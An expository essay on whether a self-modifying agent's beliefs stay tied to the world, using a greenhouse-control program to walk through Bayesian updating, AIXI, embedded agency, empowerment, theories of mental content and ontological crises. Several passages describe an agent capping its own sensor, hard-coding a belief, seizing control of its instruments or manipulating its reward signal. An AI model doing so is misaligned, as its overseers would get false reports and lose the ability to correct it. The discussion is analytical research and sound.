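# Whether an agent can keep its beliefs anchored to the world as it rewrites itself and gains power

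## What it means for an agent's beliefs to stay anchored to the world

In artificial intelligence and much of philosophy, an agent is anything that takes in observations and acts on them. Many agents also have beliefs, which are internal states that represent how things are. A belief is anchored when it is about something in the world, is roughly accurate about it, and would change if that thing were different. Most theories of belief assume that the agent's senses keep working and that its learning rules stay fixed. But an agent that can alter its own sensors, rewrite its learning rules and rearrange its surroundings partly controls the link between its beliefs and the facts. Research on what happens then is scattered across agent foundations (the mathematical theory of idealised agents), epistemology, philosophy of mind, learning theory and control theory.

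Suppose a program runs a greenhouse. Every minute it reads a thermometer inside, stores a number as its estimate of the air temperature, and sets the heating. The program can use a motor to slide an insulated cap over the thermometer, and it can edit its own code.

Suppose first that the thermometer left the factory reading three degrees high. The stored number is still about the air temperature and rises and falls with it, but it is always three degrees too high, so only accuracy has failed. Suppose instead that the thermometer is calibrated correctly, but the program edits one line of its code so that it stores 20 whatever the thermometer reads. If a good heater happens to hold the air at 20, the belief is still about the air and is correct for every minute in the log. Yet if the heater had failed overnight, the number would have stayed at 20 while the tomatoes froze. The program has lost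 responsiveness, and comparing its past beliefs with past temperatures would not reveal the loss, because responsiveness concerns what the program would have believed had the facts been different.

Content, or what a belief is about, is harder to isolate, because a belief must be about something before it can be accurate or responsive. Suppose the cap closes over the thermometer and stays closed, and over the following months the program revises its code until the stored number serves only to predict the next reading. The number is now accurate and responsive, but it is about the air under the cap instead of the greenhouse air. Someone could reply that the number is still about the greenhouse air and has become a bad estimate of it. Choosing between these descriptions requires a theory of what gives an internal state its content, and philosophers disagree about that.

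### Belief as probability

The usual model behind such examples is a loop in which the agent acts and the environment returns an observation. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) reduces this loop to a finite set of actions, a finite set of observations, and two functions. The agent is a function from the history so far to a probability for each action, and the environment is a function from the history so far to a probability for each observation. Swapping the names of the sets turns either function into the other. This definition does not include beliefs, which enter the model with an internal state, or memory. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) places this memory between sensor and actuator, so that sensor readings change the memory and the memory helps to select the action. In the greenhouse, the stored number is that memory.

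One number is a crude belief. Bayesian orthodoxy, as *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) describes it, represents an agent's belief state as a probability measure, which spreads degrees of belief over the possibilities. Say the greenhouse program gives probability 0.1 to the hypothesis that the heater has failed and 0.9 to the hypothesis that it works. A reading below 15 degrees has probability 0.9 if the heater has failed and 0.2 if it works, since people sometimes leave the door open. Such a reading arrives. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis h after evidence e:

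P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

The numerator is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The denominator, the overall probability of a cold reading, is 0.09 plus 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.27. So the probability that the heater has failed rises from 0.1 to one third. A second cold reading raises it to about 0.69, if the two readings are related only through the state of the heater.

With the cap on, a cold reading is equally likely under both hypotheses. If the program knows about the cap, P(e | h) equals P(e), and its probability stays at 0.1 however many readings come in. It is applying Bayes' rule correctly, but its belief about the heater is not responsive at all. If the program doesn't know about the cap and keeps using the old figures of 0.9 and 0.2, its belief will change, but only with the temperature under the cap.

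The starting value of 0.1 is a prior, the probability that the agent gives a hypothesis before it has evidence. The hypotheses the agent can consider make up its hypothesis class, which here has two members. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare hypotheses to experts whom the agent trusts according to their record. Error can be measured as surprise, in bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability given to what happened. Bayes' rule guarantees that the agent's total surprise never exceeds that of any hypothesis by more than the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior. For a hypothesis that starts at 0.1, the excess is at most about 3.3 bits, however long the run. A hypothesis that starts at zero has no such guarantee, and no evidence can raise its probability.

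### The universal prior and AIXI

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed deriving the prior from every possible program at once. If a universal machine, meaning a computer able to run any program, is fed coin flips as its input, the chance that it produces a given output is that output's weight under the universal prior. Shorter programs turn up more often. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) explains that each additional bit of length halves a program's weight, because each bit has two possible states. For example, a program that makes the greenhouse heater always follow its switch begins with 1,024 times the weight of one that is ten bits longer and makes an exception for Sundays. Both fit the greenhouse log until its first Sunday, which eliminates one of them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents the scheme as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation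 that fits with Occam's preference for simple ones. The guarantee about experts applies here too. If the shortest program for the true environment has K bits, not knowing it at the start adds at most about K bits to the forecaster's total surprise.

Marcus Hutter turned this forecaster into an agent called AIXI. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) gives its formula. In each cycle, AIXI keeps every program that, given the actions so far, would have produced the observations and rewards so far, and weights each program by its length. It then calculates the average total reward for each available action up to some horizon, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step, and takes the action with the highest average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable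 environments with these weights, though another agent may well do better in any particular environment. AIXI is also uncomputable, so nobody can run it.

Researchers dispute how much the choice of prior matters. *A Philosophical Treatise* calls the universal prior completely objective. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) objects that the prior's weights depend on the choice of universal machine, so different machines yield different predictions. Defenders answer that translating between machines takes only a fixed number of bits and that the predictions of different universal priors converge as data accumulate. *A Dilemma* accepts that they converge but denies that the prior can serve as a foundation for inference, partly because no scientist or machine could compute it.

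The appeal to convergence has some force for a forecaster who only watches, but much less for an agent that acts, because the agent's choices determine which data it receives. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that acting on a universal prior leads to too little exploration and that AIXI retains the bias of its prior indefinitely. AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the worst possible result when judged by the weights of a different universal machine. A greenhouse program that is initially confident that opening the roof vent kills the plants will leave the vent shut and never learn otherwise. So even an agent with unlimited computation can have inaccurate beliefs about the actions it avoids.

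### Agents outside their world and agents inside it

AIXI also models itself as interacting with the environment from outside, with a policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist for this reason. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difference between dualistic and embedded agents with two characters. Alexei, the dualistic agent, plays a video game, seeing only the screen and touching only the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy, the embedded agent, lives inside the world she is trying to influence and is made of the same stuff as the rest of it.

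The greenhouse program is embedded, although its designers may have drawn it as a box with an arrow in and an arrow out. It is far smaller than its world. Its chip could not store the state of every leaf, let alone a complete description of a greenhouse that contains the chip. Alexei can start with all the possible games and rule out those that conflict with what he sees, but Emmy cannot hold even one complete and correct hypothesis. She therefore loses realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses an agent considers. Many guarantees about learning need this assumption. Demski and Garrabrant are happy with idealisations that nobody can run, but they object that AIXI reaches its understanding by being much bigger than its environment, which assumes away the difficulty that a theory of embedded agents has to explain.

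The world can also alter an embedded agent. Damp can corrupt the memory that stores the program's estimate, and a technician can replace its code. An agent can also alter itself through self-modification, which is any action that changes its own code, learning rule, goals or memory, such as the edit that fixed the stored temperature at 20. Sliding the cap over the thermometer changes the program's inputs but not its code. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau use the term "delusion box" for any device that lets an agent set its own inputs.

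Finally, an embedded agent has to reason about itself. To forecast tomorrow's air temperature, the program must forecast what heating it will choose, and that choice depends on the forecast. Alexei can treat each button as an input to a function and compare the outputs, but Emmy's choice of action is itself a fact about her environment. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this makes it unclear what it means to say another action would have been better. They add that the complications of embedding are connected. For example, an agent can improve itself because it has parts, and a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it harder to separate what the agent does from what the world does.

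### Power, and one way to measure it

Power, for an agent in the loop, is how far its actions determine what happens and what it later observes. One existing measure is empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. It treats the world as a noisy line running from the agent's actions to its own later sensor readings, and asks how many bits the line could carry. In the definition that Salge and colleagues give,

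empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing A, of I(A; S)

where A is a sequence of actions, S is the sensor reading that follows it, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If every action has a definite outcome, the formula shrinks to the logarithm of the number of different readings that the agent can bring about. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. An agent that can step in four directions or stand still has 5ⁿ possible sequences of n moves, but many sequences end on the same square, and empowerment counts only the squares.

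If a greenhouse heater has four settings, each with its own steady thermometer reading, the program that controls it has two bits of empowerment. If a cap over the thermometer keeps the reading the same whatever the heater does, empowerment drops to zero, although the program can still overheat or freeze every plant in the building. Empowerment counts only information that is both actionable and perceivable, as *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) puts it. Empowerment can overstate the program's control as well as understate it. If the program is wired to the thermometer so that it can set the display to any of 256 values, its empowerment rises to eight bits without any change in the air temperature. An agent that took control of its own instruments would therefore score higher on this measure without gaining any control over the greenhouse.

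Empowerment also leaves out goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare it with a measure built from the probability that a person would attain each of a range of goals if they pursued it. They prove that an interface offering unlimited capacity over things irrelevant to every goal can score higher on empowerment, by any margin, than an interface that lets the person attain all the goals. In their simulations of random one-step environments, the two measures correlated but agreed on which state was best only about half the time. Empowerment is still a fair measure of how much an agent can affect its own observations, which is a large part of what matters for anchoring.

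Responsiveness also has a related formal measure, plasticity, which Abel and colleagues define as the influence of an agent's observations on its actions, again measured in bits and taken at its maximum over a chosen set of environments. An agent that always does the same thing has none. They prove that the sum of an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same stretch of interaction cannot exceed a ceiling set by the length of the stretch and the number of available actions and observations. For example, a program that sets one on-off switch and receives one hot-or-cold reading each minute has roughly sixty bits an hour to divide between plasticity and empowerment. They illustrate the tradeoff with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room the lever does nothing and the light follows a coin flip, so the mouse gets as much new information from the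 light as it can. In the rightmost room the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns from the light only what it has just done.

The theorem shows a trade-off between power and responsiveness only within a single stretch of time, so an agent may alternate between periods of control and periods of responsiveness. Plasticity also concerns actions rather than beliefs, though Abel and colleagues suggest a variant for internal states, which would come closer to belief. Most importantly, plasticity counts the influence of observations regardless of what produced them. If a broken thermometer emitted random numbers, they could change the greenhouse program's actions all day, and its plasticity would be high even though the air temperature had no effect on it. Anchoring requires the influence to begin with the fact that the belief is about.

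### Epistemic stability

As a working definition, an agent is epistemically stable if its beliefs stay anchored to the world as it changes itself and gains power. The literature has no settled definition, and it uses this and similar terms in other ways. Das (2016), in a philosophy thesis titled *Epistemic stability*, argues that someone with a rational belief couldn't easily have given it up after reflecting on its credentials, and that misleading evidence couldn't easily have destroyed someone's knowledge. Leitgeb's stability theory of belief, on which *Probabilistically stable revision* builds, requires an agent's strongest all-or-nothing belief to be resilient to new information. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses "epistemic instability" for language models that judge the same thing inconsistently. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5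 flagged a step in one logical proof as an error but accepted a step of the same form in another. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can choose how to rewrite itself or build a successor, it will only build one that thinks similarly in that respect.

These notions mostly concern whether a belief, a judgement or a way of thinking stays the same, whereas an anchored belief changes when its subject changes. The program that always stores 20 is perfectly consistent, its belief is immune to new information, and it might copy the faulty line into every later version of itself, but its belief isn't anchored. The two overlap, though, because a belief that collapsed at the first misleading reading would also be poorly anchored, so Das's concern with misleading evidence is relevant here. An agent that intends to keep its learning rule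 sound through many rewrites also needs something like Yudkowsky's property.

The question is which of content, accuracy and responsiveness survive as an agent becomes more capable, and under what assumptions. There is little reason to expect the same answer for each. A larger model of the greenhouse should make the program's forecasts more accurate. A stronger heater makes a fixed belief of 20 come true more often, which hides that the belief no longer responds to anything. Wider access to its own code lets the program repair a faulty estimate, but also lets it change what it is estimating, perhaps without detecting the change.

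## What makes an internal state a belief about something, and what keeps it so when concepts change

Once the greenhouse program's thermometer has sat under its cap for months, the stored number is either an accurate belief about the air under the cap or a bad estimate of the greenhouse air. The variable's name doesn't decide which, because the programmers could change it from, say, "air temperature" to "x7" throughout the code and the heater would still switch on and off at the same times.

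In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the name "symbol grounding problem" to the general question of how a system's symbols can mean something to the system itself, and not only to the people who read them. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains Harnad's point by noting that the symbols in a book have no meaning for the book. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. She can look up a word, then every word in its definition, and carry on forever without finding out that any of them is about horses. Harnad called this predicament a merry-go-round, according to *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015).

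Harnad built on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's criticism applies only to symbolic AI, while Searle's also covers neural networks, and that Harnad thought the symbol grounding problem could be solved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes his solution. The senses produce analogue copies of the patterns that objects project onto them, and the system reduces these copies to the features that distinguish a category. Elementary symbols name the categories, and the system combines these symbols to form others. For example, a system with grounded symbols for horses and stripes can form one for zebras before it encounters a zebra. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* calls the symbol grounding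 problem ill-posed because it inherits the assumption that minds are physical symbol systems.

A wire connects the greenhouse number to a thermometer, which grounds the number in a crude way. The number depends on a voltage, which depends on the sensor's temperature, which depends on the air under the cap, which depended on the greenhouse air while the cap was open. A theory of content has to identify which link in this chain the number is about and allow for the number to be wrong about it.

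### Causes and information

A theory of representation has to allow for mistakes, and the simplest one, on which a state represents whatever causes it, does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. If their cat-representation stands for whatever causes it, it stands for cats or crumpled paper, and they have made no mistake. Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem. It also arises without mistakes, as when talk of a friend's childhood dog reminds someone of their own childhood cat, since the talk causes the thought but is not what the thought is about.

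Statistical information does no better than causes at explaining what makes an internal state a belief about something. Information theory has no concept of misinformation, as *Dialogue on what it means for something to have a function* points out, and a brain can represent Santa Claus without any causal link to him. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) take it to be uncontroversial that correlation alone cannot make a system's states meaningful to the system.

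Fred Dretske's answer was that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In his terms, a state R indicates a condition C if the probability of C given R is one, as long as certain background conditions hold. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor, but it would stop doing so if squirrels began to ring doorbells too. A state has the function of indicating C if some process recruited it to control behaviour because it indicated C. It can fail to perform that function, so it can represent C when C is absent.

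Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them leads them up into water with more oxygen, where they die. Dretske saw that this can equally be described as a mistake about where the oxygen is or as a correct indication of the local magnetic field, depending on what the magnets have the function of indicating. He therefore required that a creature be able to learn new signals of the same distant condition before its state can represent that condition. If it can keep learning new signals, its state can't represent any fixed list of them. Barry Loewer replied that the list is fixed once the creature dies and stops learning, so the state could represent that complete list instead.

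On Dretske's theory, the greenhouse number could represent either of two things while the cap is open. The engineers connected it to the heater because it indicated the air temperature in the greenhouse, but it did so only by indicating the temperature of the sensor. Closing the cap makes the number false if it represents the air temperature, but leaves it true if it represents the sensor's. A program that could also learn to use an infrared camera and the droop of the leaves would more plausibly be representing the air. A rewrite can therefore change what a variable represents by adding or removing sources of evidence, even if it doesn't touch the variable. Dretske's requirement of probability one is also very strict. Fodor doubted that real cases of recruitment often meet it, and a slightly noisy thermometer wouldn't.

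Fodor's own theory does not appeal to history. A horse on a dark night may cause someone to think "cow", but only because cows cause that thought. If cows stopped causing it, horses would stop too, whereas cows would still cause it if horses did not. Fodor held that a thought is about the cause on which its other causes depend in this one-sided way, and that the dependent causes produce errors. In the greenhouse, this dependence runs in the wrong direction. The air affects the number only through the sensor, and the sensor would still affect the number if the air stopped affecting the sensor. On Fodor's theory, then, the number is about the sensor both before and after the rewrite, and the program never had a belief about the greenhouse air to lose. Fodor could answer that no single nearby signal plays the sensor's part in people, because they can recognise a cow in indefinitely many ways,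 but that answer does not apply to a program with one thermometer.

### What selection favoured a state for

Teleosemantics holds that a representation's content depends entirely on its function. On the usual account of biological function, a heart's function is to pump blood because ancestral hearts spread by pumping blood. Hearts also make a thumping sound, but evolution didn't select them for it. A diseased heart that cannot pump blood still has that function, and similarly, a representation can fail to match what it is supposed to match.

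Ruth Millikan's version, published in 1984, focuses on the systems that use a representation, which she calls its consumers. The representation's content is the condition that had to hold in the past for its consumers to do what led selection to preserve them. For example, when a beaver splashes its tail, other beavers dive for cover. This protected their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means danger. The representation didn't have to match the condition reliably, only often enough for the consumers to benefit. Millikan's theory therefore allows for the noisy thermometer that Dretske's strict definition excludes.

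In the greenhouse, the consumer is the routine that sets the heating. The engineers kept that routine because the tomatoes survived when the number matched the air around them. On Millikan's approach, the number is therefore about the greenhouse air, and it is false when the cap is closed.

What the number represents after the rewrite depends on which period of selection determines its function. A penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs that evolution selected for flight, but flying is no longer their function. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith concluded that recent selection fixes function. During the months under the cap, the program kept whichever edits improved its prediction of the next reading. If those edits are the relevant selection, the number is now about the air under the cap and is accurate. If the original design still counts, it is a false belief about the greenhouse.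 In an intermediate case, the heating routine still uses the number and the owner would delete the program if the tomatoes died. The older function is then still under selection, and the number may have two contents, one for each process that uses it.

By contrast, the edit that made the program store 20 permanently was a single change that left the heating routine in place, so the number 20 still means that the greenhouse air is at 20 degrees. It would lose that meaning only if the program changed the routines that use the number, or its standard for keeping and discarding edits, for long enough that a new function replaced the old one.

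The usual objection to teleosemantics is that a state's selection history doesn't settle what the state represents. A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, including a lead pellet. Its visual state might represent a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. In the ponds where frogs evolved, these nearly always occurred together, so selection for catching one was also selection for catching the others. The frog misperceives the pellet if the state represents a fly or frog food, but not if it represents a small dark moving thing.

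Millikan replies that the content is food, because only food explains why ancestral frogs that snapped left more descendants. Karen Neander objects that this conflicts with vision science, according to which perception represents a thing's visible surface before its hidden properties, such as nutritional value. Other critics worry that food is not specific enough. A frog doesn't benefit from eating an infected fly, or from snapping at a healthy one when a crow is nearby, so perhaps the state represents uninfected food in the absence of crows. Millikan can exclude constant background conditions such as gravity, since she counts only conditions that vary with the representation, but she can't exclude the absence of crows this way because it isn't constant.

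Paul Pietroski argued against Millikan's theory with an invented species, the kimu. A mutation gives these colour-blind animals a brain state that responds to red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. According to Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are no snorf nearby, even though a kimu would walk into a pack of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result and says that what a state represents need not be what causes it. Her answer is consistent, but it has an odd consequence for agents that people select. If a greenhouse owner keeps a control program because its errors happen to lower the gas bill, the theory may imply that the program's temperature estimates have become beliefs about gas.

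### What makes actions succeed

Frank Ramsey suggested in 1927 that a chicken's belief that a certain kind of caterpillar is poisonous might consist in its avoiding such caterpillars. The belief is true if avoiding them is useful, and avoiding them is useful if they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte developed this idea into success semantics in 1990. In his theory, a belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees that the actions caused by the belief and the agent's desires will satisfy those desires, so error shows up as a failed action.

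Suppose the stored number is 12, the target is 20, and the heating routine supplies enough heat to warm the air by eight degrees. The greenhouse reaches 20 only if its air was at 12. So the stored 12 is true if and only if the greenhouse air is at 12, regardless of the voltage or the sensor. Reaching 20 also requires a working heater and a closed door. A defender of this account must either assign these conditions to other beliefs, which a simple program may not have, or include them in the content of the number.

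The theory also needs desires to have content before it can assign content to beliefs. David Papineau, who combined the two approaches, says a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour it. Suppose a desire for food and some belief together send a person to the fridge. Going there would satisfy the desire only if the fridge contained food, so the belief is that there is food in the fridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a completely new desire, such as a wish to dance around a magnolia tree wearing carrots for horns, has no history of selection. Papineau can reply that people build new desires from concepts that older desires have already given content, but he then has to say why some beliefs and desires get their content this way and others get it directly.

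Under success semantics, the content of a belief depends on the agent's goals. If the rewritten program still tries to keep the greenhouse at 20, its number is still about the greenhouse air, and its actions fail because the number is wrong. If the rewrite also replaces that goal with predicting the next reading, the same number, stored in the same place, is now about the air under the cap. An agent that edits its goals may therefore change what its beliefs are about without editing the beliefs.

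### Swampman, and Demski's version for artificial agents

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby, destroying his body and by coincidence turning the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica walks home and starts writing philosophy. Davidson believed it would have no thoughts, since it had never met the friends it seemed to recognise or learned any of the words it used. Most people find this hard to accept, which counts against any theory that bases a thought's content on its history.

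According to Abram Demski's *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a claim about what content is in the actual world, like the claim that water is H₂O. Imagining a different liquid that behaves exactly like water doesn't refute the claim about water. Demski adds that Swampman's thoughts may start without content but soon acquire it, because his brain begins correcting them as he looks around. Only theories that count learning as a form of selection, alongside evolution, can use this second defence.

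In *Teleosemantics!*, Demski gives his own version without the biology, in which a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. He had previously thought of beliefs as a map of the world, but a map has meaning only for its readers, whose thoughts would need maps of their own. A map also need not be about the place it fits best. If a blindfolded person in Paris believes that they are in London, their detailed mental map is still about their surroundings, even though all of it is wrong and it fits London better. The mutual information between map and world is symmetric, but the map is about the world, and not the reverse, because the process improves the fit by changing only the map.

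If an agent has a heater, its program can store 20 permanently and heat the air until the temperature matches. The air, rather than the stored number, then changes to improve the fit, so by Demski's criterion the 20 looks less like a belief than a target.

The definition also applies to artificial systems. Evolution optimised people, people optimised gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors), and gradient descent optimised language models. Demski wants to use the definition to say when an AI system is honest. A liar hasn't optimised a sentence to be true, yet the sentence keeps its meaning, which he attributes to the whole linguistic community's efforts to keep its words accurate. Policing an AI system's honesty would mean bringing the system into such a community.

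Demski distinguishes two senses of optimisation in response to the Swampman case. In the historical sense, something is optimised only if a process actually optimised it. In the structural sense, it only has to be arranged as if a process had optimised it, so that assuming a purpose predicts its features well. Under the structural sense, Swampman has thoughts immediately. "1+1=2" also has meaning if drifting gas atoms spell it by chance, which the historical sense rules out. Demski treats this as a choice between two usable definitions and admits that his discussion is too loose for firm conclusions.

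The choice between the historical and structural senses matters in practice for an agent that rewrites itself. Suppose the greenhouse program writes a replacement for its whole temperature module and switches to it at midnight, before the new module has ever run. At that point, its states have content in the historical sense only if the search that produced the module was a search for something that tracks the greenhouse air. They have content in the structural sense if the module would track the air well, however the program found it. The historical sense seems more useful here, because the structural one makes it hard to determine which of several perfectly correlated things a module is about. The drawback of the historical sense is that nobody can work out the module's content from its code without knowing what the search rewarded.

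### Translating an old model into a new one

So far the program has modeled the greenhouse as having one air temperature, which it might get right or wrong. A more capable program might discover that the model itself is wrong, because warm air collects under the roof, cool air lies along the floor, and the greenhouse has no single temperature. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc calls the problem this creates for an agent's goals an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopt a quantum model in which atoms are not fundamental. De Blanc notes that an agent like AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal concerns only its inputs, which every model has to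 predict. He rejects this solution because builders care about the environment and the agent may learn to manipulate its reward signal.

He works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces an observation. A table T of transition probabilities for each action and a single table A of observation probabilities describe the model completely. The old and new models share the same actions and observations but have different states.

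To carry a goal across, de Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states to which it maps. He also needs a map back, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other. One can take a new state, translate it into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back. The outcome should be close to the new model's own prediction:

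φ⁻¹ T_old φ ≈ T_new, for every action

The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should produce nearly the same observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise from forecasting with one distribution when another is correct. A program then adjusts the maps in small steps to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

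His example is a corridor. The agent believes that it has four cells, can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten runs produced this φ, with each column showing how one new cell divides among the old ones:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
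|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The right end maps to the right end, so the map preserves the agent's goal. The middle cell has no counterpart and splits almost evenly between its neighbours. An agent whose goal was to stand in the second cell from the left would now give the new second cell a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, and the agent cannot determine from either model whether that is correct. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point, but the middle cell comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276 and as each of its two neighbours with a probability of about 0.36. The search also found several different local optima, so two agents with the same pair of models could settle on different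 maps.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, though an agent that modifies itself may well change them. He leaves that case to others.

### Keeping the referent while the theory changes

De Blanc's map depends only on the structure of the two models. If a lorry moved the program's chip overnight to an identical greenhouse, the old and new models would match perfectly, and φ would map every state to itself. But the estimate the program stored before the move was about the first greenhouse.

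In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed theories on which reference depends mainly on this kind of causal history. Kripke argued that a name gets its referent when someone first applies it, and that later speakers who pick up the name from earlier ones refer to the same thing, even if most of what they believe about it is false. Putnam argued that "water" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples that people called water. Someone who used the word in 1700 was therefore talking about H₂O, even if some of their beliefs about it were false. The chemists who later discovered its composition corrected such beliefs without changing what the word referred to. On such a theory, the greenhouse program could replace every equation in its model and still have beliefs about the same air, if the new variable takes over from the old one in the right way.

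Inheritance can fail to preserve a referent even if everyone means to preserve it. Gareth Evans gave the example of "Madagascar", which was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied the name to the island, and later speakers followed him. Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information speakers associate with it, which for "Madagascar" became the island. The number under the cap is similar, because each version of the program copies the variable faithfully from the one before, while the air under the cap gradually becomes the source of nearly everything stored in that variable.

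Causal theories have their own version of the frog problem. The air that the engineers used to calibrate the thermometer was a sample of greenhouse air, but also of gas and of whatever lay within a centimetre of the sensor. Causal contact alone can't determine which of these kinds the variable refers to, so something else must, and the obvious candidate is how the heating routine uses the variable.

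### When two models must share a variable

Causal history may fix a referent without giving an agent any way to find it in a new model. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* addresses this practical problem. Most variables in an agent's model are latent, meaning the agent infers them instead of observing them. Trees, other people's happiness and the positions of atoms are all latent. Wentworth asks which variables, if any, in the environment or in another agent's model correspond to these latent ones, and what "correspond" means.

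Wentworth is mainly interested in human values, which depend on latent variables in people's models of the world. Someone may want ghosts to actually be happy, not just seem happy, but there are no ghosts. An AI system that tries to help this person can use the person's model, which may predict badly, or its own, which may not include the things the person values. Beliefs have the same problem. People usually measure a model's accuracy by how well it predicts observations, so it is unclear what it means to estimate a latent variable accurately if the variable corresponds to nothing. Wentworth is more hopeful about trees, because an alien with a very different model could still notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

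Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this hope into a theorem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Alice's model explains them with a latent variable Λ_A and Bob's with Λ_B. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Agreement: both models give the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: in each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent variable is known, so that it accounts for everything that connects them.

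Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever latent variable he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies a third condition:

- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ_A, and so is X₂ alone.

A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. This is enough for Alice to be sure of a translation, because X₁ and X₂ each determine her variable Λ_A and so share the information about it. By mediation, Bob's variable contains everything they share, so it must determine hers. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since knowing either one makes the two independent, and Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each observable determines her variable. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, his variable and Alice's determine each other.

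Exact natural latents are rare, but the theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, flipped a thousand times and then a thousand more. The two batches nearly always have the same majority result, and the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then implies that the bias determines this majority to within about 0.12 bits. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a more useful example. Any moderately large portion of the gas gives almost the same temperature, and the detailed states of well-separated portions are nearly independent once the temperature is known.

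Suppose the greenhouse has probes at its north and south ends, and a fan keeps the air well mixed. Either probe is enough to find the temperature, and apart from that shared temperature, their readings fluctuate independently. If the program replaces its model with one about molecules and air currents, and the new model makes the same predictions for the two probes and explains the connection between them, then the old temperature can be computed from whatever the new model uses to explain that connection. This holds even if the two models disagree about everything else. If the fan breaks and the program compares a probe under the roof with one on the floor, neither reading determines the other layer's temperature, so the guarantee no longer holds, much as de Blanc's map failed for the middle cell.

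The theorem covers a single latent variable, while condensation, a theory that Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, covers whole systems of them. *Condensation and relevance* describes the hope behind both, that agents that agree on a few objective observables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, will under further assumptions also share many abstract concepts. According to *Research directions in condensation*, a survey of open problems, the variables of two models should match one-to-one if two conditions hold. Each variable must be recoverable from any large enough part of the data it affects, and the variables must operate at clearly different scales. Without that separation of scales, the survey's prediction is only that a small group of variables in one model will determine each variable in the other. For example, in a picture of a tree, the tree's position and a branch's shape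 are separate variables if the branch is tiny, but a large branch reveals a lot about the tree.

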